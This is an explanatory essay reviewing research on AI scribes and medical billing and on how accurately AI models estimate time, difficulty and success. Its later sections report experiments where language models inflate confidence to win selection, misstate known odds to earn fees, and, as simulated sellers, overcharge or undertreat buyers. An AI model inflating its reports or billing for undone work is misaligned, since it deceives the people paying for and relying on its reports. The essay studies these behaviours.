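Two studies by university researchers compare doctors who had an AI scribe with doctors who didn't. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, used records from the University of California San Francisco's health system, where most of them work. Their main sample covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. They measured how each doctor's billing changed after adoption and subtracted the change among doctors without a scribe over the same period. This largely removes the effect of national trends and new billing rules, which affect both groups.

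Doctors with an AI scribe billed 0.04 more billing points per visit, worth about $1.30 at Medicare's 2025 rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, and their total billing rose by 1.81 points a week, or about $3,044 a year. Doctors chose whether to use the scribe, so those who did may have been changing in other ways too, although users' and non-users' billing had moved in parallel beforehand.

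Insurers didn't reject more of the adopters' claims. That is mildly reassuring, but insurers judge claims from the paperwork, and AI scribes produce better paperwork. Holmgren and colleagues say their data can't distinguish upcoding (billing a higher level than the visit justified) from accurate coding or additional care.

Other estimates are much higher. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute study in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, about four times the San Francisco figure. One vendor advertises a gain of $13,000 a year per clinician. Hospitals that gained a lot and their vendors have more reason to publicize the results.

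Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 doctors in a large hospital network that introduced Abridge's AI scribe in stages. Abridge gave the researchers administrative support. With access to the scribe, each doctor saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. Work points rose by about 35 a month. The researchers report this as 21 percent of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15 percent of that. Six extra visits at 2.80 points each would add only 17 points, so other services presumably supplied much of the rest.

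The paper's abstract attributes the gains to time freed for patients, and its introduction states that the shift to complex visits reflects care delivered "rather than an increase in coding intensity". The study can't support that second claim because it counts billed levels without checking them against the conversations. The paper also suggests that doctors may now bill correctly for visits they used to underbill, which would be an increase in coding intensity, even if a legitimate one.

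### Better notes or inflated bills?

Insurers argue that hospitals now bill for sickness they don't treat. Hospitals answer that they are finally recording what they do. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August by the hospitals' lobby, attributes the rise to older and sicker patients, changes in the coding rules and simpler care moving out of hospitals. It adds that clinicians remain legally responsible for the codes.

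Some of this is convincing. The 2021 rule change did affect office visits, and if simple cases leave the hospital, the remaining ones will be more complex on average. But the fact sheet also cites a 5 percent rise in the hospital case-mix index as a sign that patients are sicker. Hospitals calculate that index from the codes they assign, so heavier coding would raise it even if the patients hadn't changed. Aging and national rules also wouldn't easily explain why a tenth of hospitals moved so much faster than the rest.

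Human review may also be a weaker safeguard than the association implies. In the Abridge study, doctors left 80 to 90 percent of the AI's text unchanged in the notes they kept, and they accepted more of it as they gained experience. This could mean the notes were good or that the doctors had stopped reading closely.

Hospitals accuse insurers of upcoding too. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more diagnoses. The fact sheet cites an estimate from Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. The accusation is well supported and is a good reason to be wary of insurers' estimates, but it isn't evidence about whether the mothers had anemia.

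Health systems all face the same price list, so if each one adjusts its software to find every billable detail, their bills will rise together without any contact between them. This weakens Trilliant's argument that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their vendors. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, Oakes herself says the tools may be "pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how they are tuned. The operator or the vendor would choose that tuning.

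Comparing bills from before and after the AI scribe was introduced can't show whether it corrected underbilling or inflated the bills. The claims show the woman's knee visit going from level 3 to level 4 whether the true level was 4 and the visit had been underbilled, or the true level was 3 and the scribe inflated it. A comparison group helps isolate how much of the change the scribe caused, but measuring inflation requires the true level, which isn't in the claims. Both correction and inflation are probably happening, but nobody has measured how much of each.

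Recordings of visits could provide the missing measure of billing inflation. Reviewers paid by neither side could listen to a random sample and assign each visit a billing level without knowing what the doctor billed. The average gap between their levels and the billed ones would be the inflation. If some doctors in the sample still wrote their own notes, the same review would show how much they underbill. Trilliant also favors such audits, and Dai and colleagues recommend that health systems compare randomly selected recordings with the signed notes.

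The recordings often don't last long enough. The network in the Abridge study keeps them for 30 days, and GAO warns that some tools may not store them at all. GAO also warns that few independent studies have measured accuracy. The one figure it cites is a developer's claim that its coding software was more than 95 percent accurate, and the developer benefits from a high figure.

Without recordings, the next best evidence is a matching change in treatment. This works for a diagnosis that normally leads to a claim for treatment, such as a transfusion. It works less well for an office visit, where much of what the insurer pays for is the doctor's thinking.

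An accurate note can raise a bill without improving anyone's care. Oakes gives the example of a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130 for the same treatment. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate, but that some "clinically just don't really matter". These bills would pass an audit. With no false report to punish, insurers would have to adjust their prices if they had set them when doctors routinely left things out of their notes.

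### Paying one level less

Payers have started to act without waiting for better evidence. In a PwC survey, nearly 70 percent of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising costs (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term but bring savings in the long term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

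In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Dai and colleagues report that Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews. Many other insurers look for doctors whose bills are unusually high and pay those claims one level lower, an average difference of about $50, according to the Advisory Board (2026).

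Automatic downcoding is cheap and reduces the reward for inflated claims, but it also cuts payment for honest ones. Suppose an insurer takes $50 off each of 100 level 4 claims, of which 20 are inflated. It saves $1,000 on the inflated claims but withholds $4,000 that it owes on the other 80. Doctors can appeal, but an hour of a clerk's time may cost as much as a successful appeal brings in. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often make these cuts without reading the records and often reverse them on appeal.

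Checking only unusually high bills limits the harm, but it still flags doctors whose bills are high because they treat the sickest patients. If an insurer regularly pays level 4 claims as level 3, a doctor who reports honestly loses money, while one who bills a level too high gets the right amount.

An insurer can also lower its rates for everyone. Dai and colleagues warn that this would hurt clinics that adopt scribes late, since they would get the lower rates without having had the earlier gains. Small practices and clinics for poor patients are the most likely to adopt late. Rules like Cigna's could add to the pressure, because a doctor who still types her own short notes is less able to prove that a visit was level 4. Buying a scribe may be the simplest way for her to protect an honest claim.

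## How accurate are AI estimates of time, difficulty and confidence when nothing is at stake?

An AI model can overestimate even when nobody gains from it, as the coding agents did when they overrated their own scores. So before blaming the operator's stake for a high figure on the furniture importer's invoice, a payer needs a baseline for how far, and in which direction, the model errs when nobody profits from a high number.

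University researchers and others with no commercial interest have measured how accurate AI estimates of confidence and running time are when nothing is at stake. The largest study of time savings, however, comes from a company with something to sell.

### Anthropic's 80 percent

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the company's model, Claude, to analyze 100,000 conversations from its chat service. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed without AI and how many minutes the user had spent, including reading, typing and thinking. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. The most extreme example was curriculum development, which Claude estimated at 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it.

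Claude guessed both how long the task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. For the time with AI, it read the transcript and inferred how long the user had spent, including any work outside the chat that seemed relevant. Anthropic's two checks covered only the time without AI.

Anthropic first checked whether the wording of the question mattered. It had Claude judge 1,800 conversations several times, asking in one version about an "employee with appropriate skills" and in another about a "skilled professional". The answers correlated closely, at 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that the estimates are stable, but a model that always gave double the true time would pass the same test.

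The second check compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from the tickets that open-source projects use to track their work. The rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own, where 1 means the tasks are in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Claude's result is respectable because it saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

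Anthropic's conclusion that Claude is only slightly worse than the developers at estimating time holds for the order of the tasks. On a second measure, which also reflects how much longer one task took than another, the developers scored 0.67 and Claude 0.46. Squaring these figures shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45 percent of the variation in (logarithmic) time, and Claude's for 21 percent. Neither measure would change if a model multiplied every estimate by the same number. Showing Claude ten tasks with their true times hardly helped. The second measure rose to 0.48, but the rank correlation, which measures only order, fell to 0.39.

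Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high more often than too low. Suppose a model estimates 20 minutes for every 10-minute job and five hours for every 10-hour job. Sixty small jobs and one large job both take a person ten hours, but the model's estimates would total 20 hours for the small jobs and five for the large one. An operator that charges for time saved would gain from this error on small jobs and lose on large ones, without changing its software.

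Anthropic sells Claude, so a high estimate of the time Claude saves is good advertising. But Anthropic also published the main reasons to doubt its estimate. It says the transcripts don't show the time people later spend checking and fixing Claude's answers, and that it lacks real-world data to validate the estimates. It adds that randomized trials comparing people working with and without AI have typically found smaller savings (56, 40, 26 and 14 percent), and in some cases a loss of time.

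In a January 2026 follow-up, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude judge whether it had succeeded at each task. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, after accounting for Claude's failures, the company roughly halved its original forecast that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. A company that only wanted a high number would be unlikely to publish this correction, but the success rates behind it are also Claude's own estimates.

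### What a wrong guess does to the savings figure

Anthropic calculates the saving like this:

saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

If a job takes 15 minutes with AI and would have taken 30 without it, the time saving is 50 percent. If the model estimates that the job would have taken 60 minutes without AI, the calculated saving rises to 75 percent.

The same mistake looks larger or smaller depending on the unit. The percentage of time saved rises by half, from 50 to 75. The time savings factor (time without AI divided by time with it) doubles from 2 to 4. The minutes saved triple from 15 to 45, so an operator charging $50 per hour saved would bill $37.50 instead of $12.50. A payer who hears only the percentage could easily underestimate the cost of the error.

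The calculation can also run backwards. If the time without AI is *k* times too high, then:

true saving = 1 − *k* × (1 − reported saving)

Underestimating the time with AI has the same effect, and the two errors multiply. If the first time is twice too high and the second is half what it should be, *k* is 4. For a reported saving of 80 percent:

| Combined error (*k*) | True saving |
|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 80% |
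| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | none |

*k* would have to be between 2.2 and 4.3 to bring Anthropic's estimated saving of 80 percent down to the trial results it cites, which range from 56 to 14 percent. Errors of that size are common in AI time estimates. They may not explain the gap, because the trials covered different tasks and partly used older models. Still, an 80 percent saving estimated this way is compatible with a true saving of 20 percent, even if everyone involved is honest.

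### Time saved on work nobody would have done

In February 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tried a similar method on its own staff. It collected 5,305 transcripts that seven employees had produced in one month with Anthropic's Claude Code. It measured the time employees spent working with AI, instead of guessing it, by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message. It used GPT-5, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

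The time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across employees. The employee with the highest factor typically ran more than two agents at once.

METR checked the judge against 34 human time estimates. The judge was typically within a factor of two or three, and most of its errors were overestimates. Neither METR nor OpenAI sells Claude Code, so a commercial stake is unlikely to explain this. METR suggests several other reasons. The judge estimated times for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's employees are faster because they mostly do work they specialize in. The judge also tended to count a task as successful when the user quit without complaining, as Intercom does with customers who stop replying to Fin.

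In a small check, METR compared the judge's estimates with those of its own staff and found a correlation of 0.83. METR notes that this is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's study, but those developers had to match recorded times, which is harder than agreeing with a colleague's estimate.

Human estimates can also be too low. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a set of realistic finance tasks for testing AI, an experienced professional estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task. The analysts who did the work needed more than 18, partly because they had to follow an unfamiliar written standard. If METR's staff were similarly optimistic about their own speed, the judge was less wrong than it appears. Still, *MBABench-2.0* (2026), another finance test, tried AI time estimates first, found them too unreliable and went back to human ones.

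METR would have had two problems even with a perfect judge. The first is task substitution, which means that people use AI to do things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose an employee at the furniture importer spends half an hour having an agent build a color-coded chart of late deliveries, which would have taken her eight hours by hand. By the formula, the agent saved 7.5 hours. But she would never have made the chart without AI, so she saved no time, and although the chart may be worth having, its value isn't 7.5 hours of wages.

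METR staff often used AI for work that wouldn't otherwise have been done. One employee reviewed eight of their own code changes and judged that 3.5 of them wouldn't have existed without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47 percent of the employee's estimated time without AI. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27 percent of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without AI.

The second problem is task selection. People use AI where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of the day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at a savings factor of 4, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20 hours instead of eight, a factor of 2.5.

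METR therefore treats its factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its employees became. When it asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts.

### How long will this take you?

The time a model takes on a task is easier to define than the time a person would take without AI, and a clock can measure it, but models still estimate it poorly. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. On average, GPT-5's estimates were seven times too long, and those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were four times too long. The other two, both small open models, usually guessed too low, and their guesses bore no relation to the actual times.

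Garikaparthi argues that models have read a lot about how long work takes people but can't observe their own speed. The same 200 tokens might take four seconds on a data-center chip and 20 on a home computer, and the prompt doesn't show which one is running the model. So a model asked how long its own work takes tends to give a number on a human scale.

GPT-5 may judge how long a task takes by how hard it sounds. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that sounded harder was quicker, and GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two of them, which is worse than chance. The other three models scored near chance. However, 11 pairs is a small sample, and in some pairs the two times differed by only about a tenth of a second.

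More recent models, working as agents on longer tasks, also overestimate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, had three agents forecast how many minutes they would need for 222 tasks in programming, research and office work. They then ran the tasks without a time limit:

| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error, either direction | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times too long |
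| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times too long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | 3 times too long |

The last two columns show scatter and bias separately. Most of Sol's error is a consistent overestimate, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of it. Fable's forecasts are too high or too low by a factor of 2.6, and dividing them by 1.3 would leave most of that error. For a bill that adds up hundreds of jobs, Sol's forecasts are worse than Fable's before the correction but could be better after it. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

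Agents estimate how long a run took much more accurately after it ends than before it starts, as long as they have timestamps or a timer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long 23 finished runs had taken. With timestamps throughout the logs, Sol's answers were typically off by only 7 percent. When the researchers removed the timestamps, Sol's answers were off by a factor of 5.4 and the other two agents' by about 2.6. Short quiz questions caused most of the increase for Sol and Astra. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, all three were almost exactly right. An operator that bills for running time therefore has no good reason to ask the model for it, and a meter like Replit's is a better design.

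However, a clock can't show whether the agent was working. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to work on a task for a set period. Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs. But in 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra rechecked earlier work in 74 and went to sleep in 14 after apparently finishing. Giving an agent about 16 times longer left its score unchanged on nearly two thirds of the tasks. If the importer paid by the hour for a job with a fixed duration, an accurate timesheet could still include hours that didn't improve the result.

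The time savings formula requires an estimate of how long a task would take a person, not the model. In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models the same question about "you" and about "a skilled human professional". Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for the professional, and Sol about three times longer. For rebuilding one complex piece of software, Fable estimated eight hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. By comparison, replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10 percent.

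Anthropic's test of its own prompts covered only changes of the second, harmless kind. An operator that wants a higher number can ask how long the work would take a careful newcomer instead of an experienced bookkeeper. The model may answer that question accurately, so the operator doesn't have to tell it to exaggerate.

### Difficulty: asking a model or watching models fail

The importer's invoice charges $40 for a difficulty rating of "level 4 of 5". Such a rating can come from asking a model, or from having many models try the task and seeing which ones fail.

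Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used the second method, with a formula borrowed from school testing:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the difficulty of the task, *θ* is the ability of the model, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, the model succeeds about 73 percent of the time. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *θ* that best fit a large table of passes and failures.

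The resulting difficulty scale has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues calibrated it against human completion times. METR had already published how long people with relevant expertise take on 170 tasks. On these tasks, each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. The fit was close, with difficulty accounting for 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of time. The researchers could then estimate the human time for a new task from the models' successes and failures alone.

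The BRIDGE paper compared its estimates with those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were given the full task description and examples and asked how long an expert would need. On a set of software repairs, the two models' estimates bunched together, much as Claude's had in Anthropic's check, so long tasks didn't stand out from medium ones. On a set of hacking challenges, the models got the rough order right but consistently overestimated the times. BRIDGE's estimates were between half and double the recorded human time for 92.3 percent of those challenges.

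That comparison favors BRIDGE somewhat, because Liu and colleagues left out challenges that no model had solved, which their method can't estimate reliably. Even so, BRIDGE's estimates accounted for only 45 percent of the variation in the recorded times.

The method requires that many models have attempted the same task and that a test can decide whether they passed. Nobody has that for the importer's supplier bills. A large operator could do something similar with a few standard types of job, and a difficulty level based on failure rates would be harder to dispute than one the agent reported. If the operator has only the agent's rating, the evidence suggests that the rating may sort jobs roughly by difficulty but that the levels themselves mean little, so a price that jumps at level 4 depends on the least reliable part of the rating.

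### "Resolved" and "90 percent confident"

The largest baseline errors concern success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished repair and estimated the probability that it worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
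| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

At $10 for each working repair, a bill based on GPT's estimates would come to $730 for repairs worth $350, even though the experiment offered no reward for a high estimate. So if an operator's agent claims 73 successes in 100 hard jobs and an audit finds 35, the payer shouldn't accept the claim as a bill. But the size of the error alone doesn't show that the fee per success caused the gap.

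Three quarters of the way through the work, Claude's average forecast fell to 17 percent, which was too low. It fell about as much for repairs that later succeeded as for those that failed, so the drop did little to predict which repairs would succeed. A baseline measured at one stage of the work can't simply be applied to another.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. In 87 percent of cases, the three models agreed before starting work on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. These were forecasts, not reviews of finished work, and the tasks were unusually hard. The result is still a reason for caution about schemes like Zendesk's, in which one model checks another's conversations, because two models can make the same mistake without a common interest.

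When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points, but the cost per review roughly doubled. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so a payer could get the same benefit by measuring the error on a reference sample (a random set of jobs whose true outcomes someone has checked independently) and subtracting a fixed amount.

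Some of this overconfidence comes from training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. On multiple-choice questions, that training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The paper cites earlier work in which the systems that scored answers during training gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they were correct.

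The same researchers then showed each model an answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For the larger Llama model, however, two of the three methods gave a difference of less than three points. The finding suggests that an operator could get a more accurate confidence figure by presenting the agent's answer as somebody else's before asking, or a higher one by leaving the question as it is.

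Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested how much the form of the question matters. They asked five small models about their answers in three ways:

1. Give a number from 0 to 100.
2. Choose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea".
3. Answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for passing.

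If a model had a stable estimate of how likely it was to be right, the number it gave, the label it chose and its decision to answer should rise and fall together. They were only weakly correlated, at 0.13 between the number and the label, −0.07 between the number and the decision, and 0.25 between the label and the decision.

The third question shows the inconsistency clearly. Answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, where *p* is the probability of being right. This is positive only when *p* is above two thirds, so a model that is really 90 percent confident should always answer. But among replies that gave a confidence of 90 or more, the model passed on the same question 27 percent of the time.

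The low correlations partly reflect how little the numbers varied, since 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and larger ones may be more consistent. But the lack of variation is a problem for a payer. If an agent reports 90 percent confidence in nearly every invoice match, nobody can use that figure to decide which matches to check.

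Other studies found that the wording matters less. *I-CALM* (2026) paraphrased a prompt in four ways for GPT-4o mini, and the accuracy of its stated confidence barely changed. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a differently constructed question shifted the results by less than 0.10 for four of five models. These findings are compatible with the others because a paraphrase keeps the question the same, while asking for a decision instead of a number, or changing whose answer it is, changes the question. Stated confidence can also be stable but wrong. Gemma-3-4B, a small model in the second study, answered 16 percent of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 78 percentage points.

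More elaborate questions don't necessarily produce better estimates. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models give several probability estimates for the same thing. Also asking them to assign a weight to each estimate raised three measures of error by about two to four percentage points. Averaging the estimates using those weights, rather than equally, made almost no difference.

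Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results, and is tested by counting how many 90 percent forecasts come true. Forecasts can be calibrated and still be useless. If an agent gets 28 of every 100 jobs right and gives each one a 28 percent chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated, but the payer can't tell which 28 to trust.

Ghosh and colleagues adjusted models' stated confidence to match past results. The adjusted confidence had an average error of only about 4 percentage points, but it stayed near the overall success rate and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. They also had the models answer each question ten times and counted how often the answers agreed. Agreement was less well calibrated, with an average error of 7 points, but on a standard measure it was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator could report the agreement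 rate instead of asking the agent how confident it is, but would have to pay for ten answers to each question.

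## Do AI models report higher numbers when higher numbers pay?

In experiments, AI models do report higher numbers, at least when the prompt states what a higher number earns. Models claim more confidence when confidence wins them the job, and AI sellers in simulated markets bill for work they haven't done unless their instructions steer them away from it. But offering models a reward for better work changes almost nothing. In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the payoff into the prompt. A deployed model that padded an invoice because its operator profits would be a different case and harder to test.

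### The same answer, reported twice

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models report on the same piece of work more than once, to separate inflation from ordinary overconfidence.

Six agents searched for documents that would answer a query. A coordinating program could use the work of only two, so it picked the two that reported the highest confidence. After each agent chose its documents and stated a first confidence, the researchers fixed both and asked the same model for a final confidence. One version of the request offered no benefit for a high report, and another described a benefit for being selected.

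On a scale from 0 to 1, reports averaged 0.218 higher when selection paid than in the neutral repeat. Among agents whose first report had been too low to win a place, 95.8 percent reported enough to cross the old cutoff when selection paid, while none did in the neutral repeat. The documents were the same in every version, so better work can't explain the rise.

The neutral repeat matters because models' reports vary even with no reward on offer. The second report differed from the first by an average of 0.185. A payer who saw one agent go from 0.6 to 0.8 would learn very little, because the effect of the reward shows up only as an average over many reports.

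Zhou and colleagues also added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. It cut the rise to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

If nearly every agent inflates its number, the coordinator may pick the wrong two. In a simulation of this problem, six specialists diagnosed a faulty database, and only two diagnoses could be passed on. The system met the test's success criterion in 90.7 percent of incidents when the agents' reports matched their own first beliefs, and in 50 percent when each agent gave the report that served it best. A program calculated those self-serving reports, so the result is an estimate of the possible damage, not a measurement of what models do when left alone.

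The agents were two copies each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, small open models from Alibaba, and of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger Chinese model. The published averages pool all three models, so they don't show whether the larger one inflated its reports as much as the small ones. The benefit was also only a score in a simulation, and the prompt stated the payoff rule, whereas the importer's bookkeeping agent may never see a price list.

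### An agent that earns a fee only if the user says yes

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) sets up a situation closer to a sale. A user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an AI agent a fee to try it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails.

Suppose the furniture importer has a job that is worth $100 if it is done correctly. An employee would need $40 worth of time, and the agent charges $10. If *p* is the agent's chance of success, the two options are worth:

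agent = 100*p* − 10

employee = 100 − 40 = 60

The importer should use the agent when *p* is above 70 percent, but she doesn't know *p* and has to rely on the agent's report. The agent earns $10 if she says yes and nothing if she says no, so it gains by reporting a high *p* regardless of the true value.

The importer's main protection is that she may stop trusting an agent that fails too often. Arghal and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to keep a profit-seeking agent honest in a two-round version of the game. If the importer believed that the agent always told the truth, she would blame each failure on bad luck. The agent could then make false claims without losing her trust, so it would start making them.

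The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge couldn't explain a wrong report. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never made the opposite error, claiming high confidence on 98 percent of the tasks it would probably complete.

The size of the stake also mattered. The researchers varied how much the current fee counted relative to future ones. The rate of false claims hardly changed at low weights but rose by 12 to 16 percentage points around the weight where the theory predicts a switch to more bluffing. Where the theory predicted that the agent would always bluff, the model did so 72 percent of the time. This was partly because it estimated a 68 percent chance that the user would accept a confident offer, when she was certain to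 accept.

In a second test, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice math questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2 percent and it got 72.6 percent right, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. Inside the game, the gap was 19.2 points, so the fee accounts for only about half of it.

The reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's confidence averaged 28.5 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it. When the model reported confidence of 90 percent or more, it was right 86.8 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent inside. At the importer's prices, the agent is worth $16.80 more per job than the employee if it is right 86.8 percent of the time, and $4 more if it is right 74 percent of the time.

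Arghal and colleagues calculate that the bluffing they measured would make a trusting user lose 68 percent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, 71 percent of that loss would remain, because discounting every report doesn't separate a true "90 percent" from a false one.

The study used one language model and a simulated user, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to other products. Still, the model had the true odds in the first test and often reported different ones, which is hard to explain as an honest error.

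### Repairs for a buyer who sees only the bill

Confidence is a forecast, while most of the lines on the importer's invoice describe work already done. Two studies test this kind of report with a market game based on the mechanic's problem. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1. In both, four sellers compete for four buyers:

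1. Each buyer has a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which.
2. Each seller posts a low price for a cheap treatment and a high price for a costly one.
3. The buyer picks a seller or stays out of the market. Staying out earns 1.6 points.
4. The seller learns what the problem is and chooses a treatment. The cheap one costs 2 points and fixes only a small problem. The costly one costs 6 and fixes either.
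5. The seller sends the bill. The buyer earns 10 points if the problem is gone, minus the price.

Suppose a cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and sells for 5, while an expensive one costs 6 and sells for 8. An honest seller earns 3 points on a small problem and 2 on a large one. A seller who always gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one earns 6 either way. A buyer with a small problem then overpays by 3 points, and a buyer with a large problem pays 8 and still has the problem.

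The researchers compared this free market with two rules. Verifiability requires the bill to match the treatment, so the seller can no longer overcharge, but at these prices the seller still earns more by giving everyone the cheap treatment. Liability requires the seller to fix the problem, but the seller can still bill a small job as a large one.

They also changed one line of the seller's prompt. It gave no objective, or told the model to maximize its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or to maximize the total payoff of both. Claude's choices depended on both the line and the rule:

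| Objective in the prompt | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dishonest | Dishonest | Overcharges |
| Own payoff | Dishonest | Dishonest | Overcharges |
| Fairness | Honest | Undertreats about half the time | Honest |
| Total payoff | Honest | Honest | Overcharges |

The surprising result in the last cell follows from the instruction. Overcharging moves points from the buyer to the seller and leaves the total unchanged, so a model told to maximize the total has no reason to avoid it. Under liability, Claude overcharged 92 percent of the time with the objective of maximizing the total, and charged the honest price 98 percent of the time with the fairness objective. An operator could truthfully tell customers that its agent serves "everyone's combined benefit" and still overcharge them.

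GPT-5.1 behaved much the same way. With no rules, it always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, whether it had no objective or had to maximize its own payoff. Under verifiability it still often undertreated, and under liability it overcharged whenever it could. The fairness and total-payoff objectives removed most of the dishonesty, although with the fairness objective it sometimes gave the costly treatment for a small problem.

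Most of these frauds were planned but never carried out, because sellers had to decide in advance how they would treat each buyer, and the AI buyers usually didn't buy. In the Claude markets, none bought anything unless sellers were liable.

Human sellers playing the same game were more honest. 15 to 20 percent chose to overcharge, and about 30 percent planned to cheat at least one buyer.

Another part of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* closely resembles the importer's situation. Human buyers faced AI sellers, and Claude was told that it was playing for a real person who would keep the money. With no rules, Claude gave every buyer the cheap treatment at the high price. But it was also told to care only about the seller's payoff, so the experiment can't show whether knowing that someone would profit made a difference by itself.

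It does show why an operator might like the result. With no rules, 66 percent of buyers approached a human seller, compared with 44 to 50 percent who approached an AI. The AI sellers still earned 5.2 to 10 points per group of four, compared with 3.2 for human sellers. The AI sellers' buyers earned at most 3.6 points, less than the 6.4 that four people would have earned by staying out.

When human sellers could choose the AI's objective, they most often picked either total payoff or their own payoff. If buyers could see the choice, sellers who had picked total payoff drew customers away from those who had picked their own, and the market worked well. The improvement disappeared when the choice was hidden.

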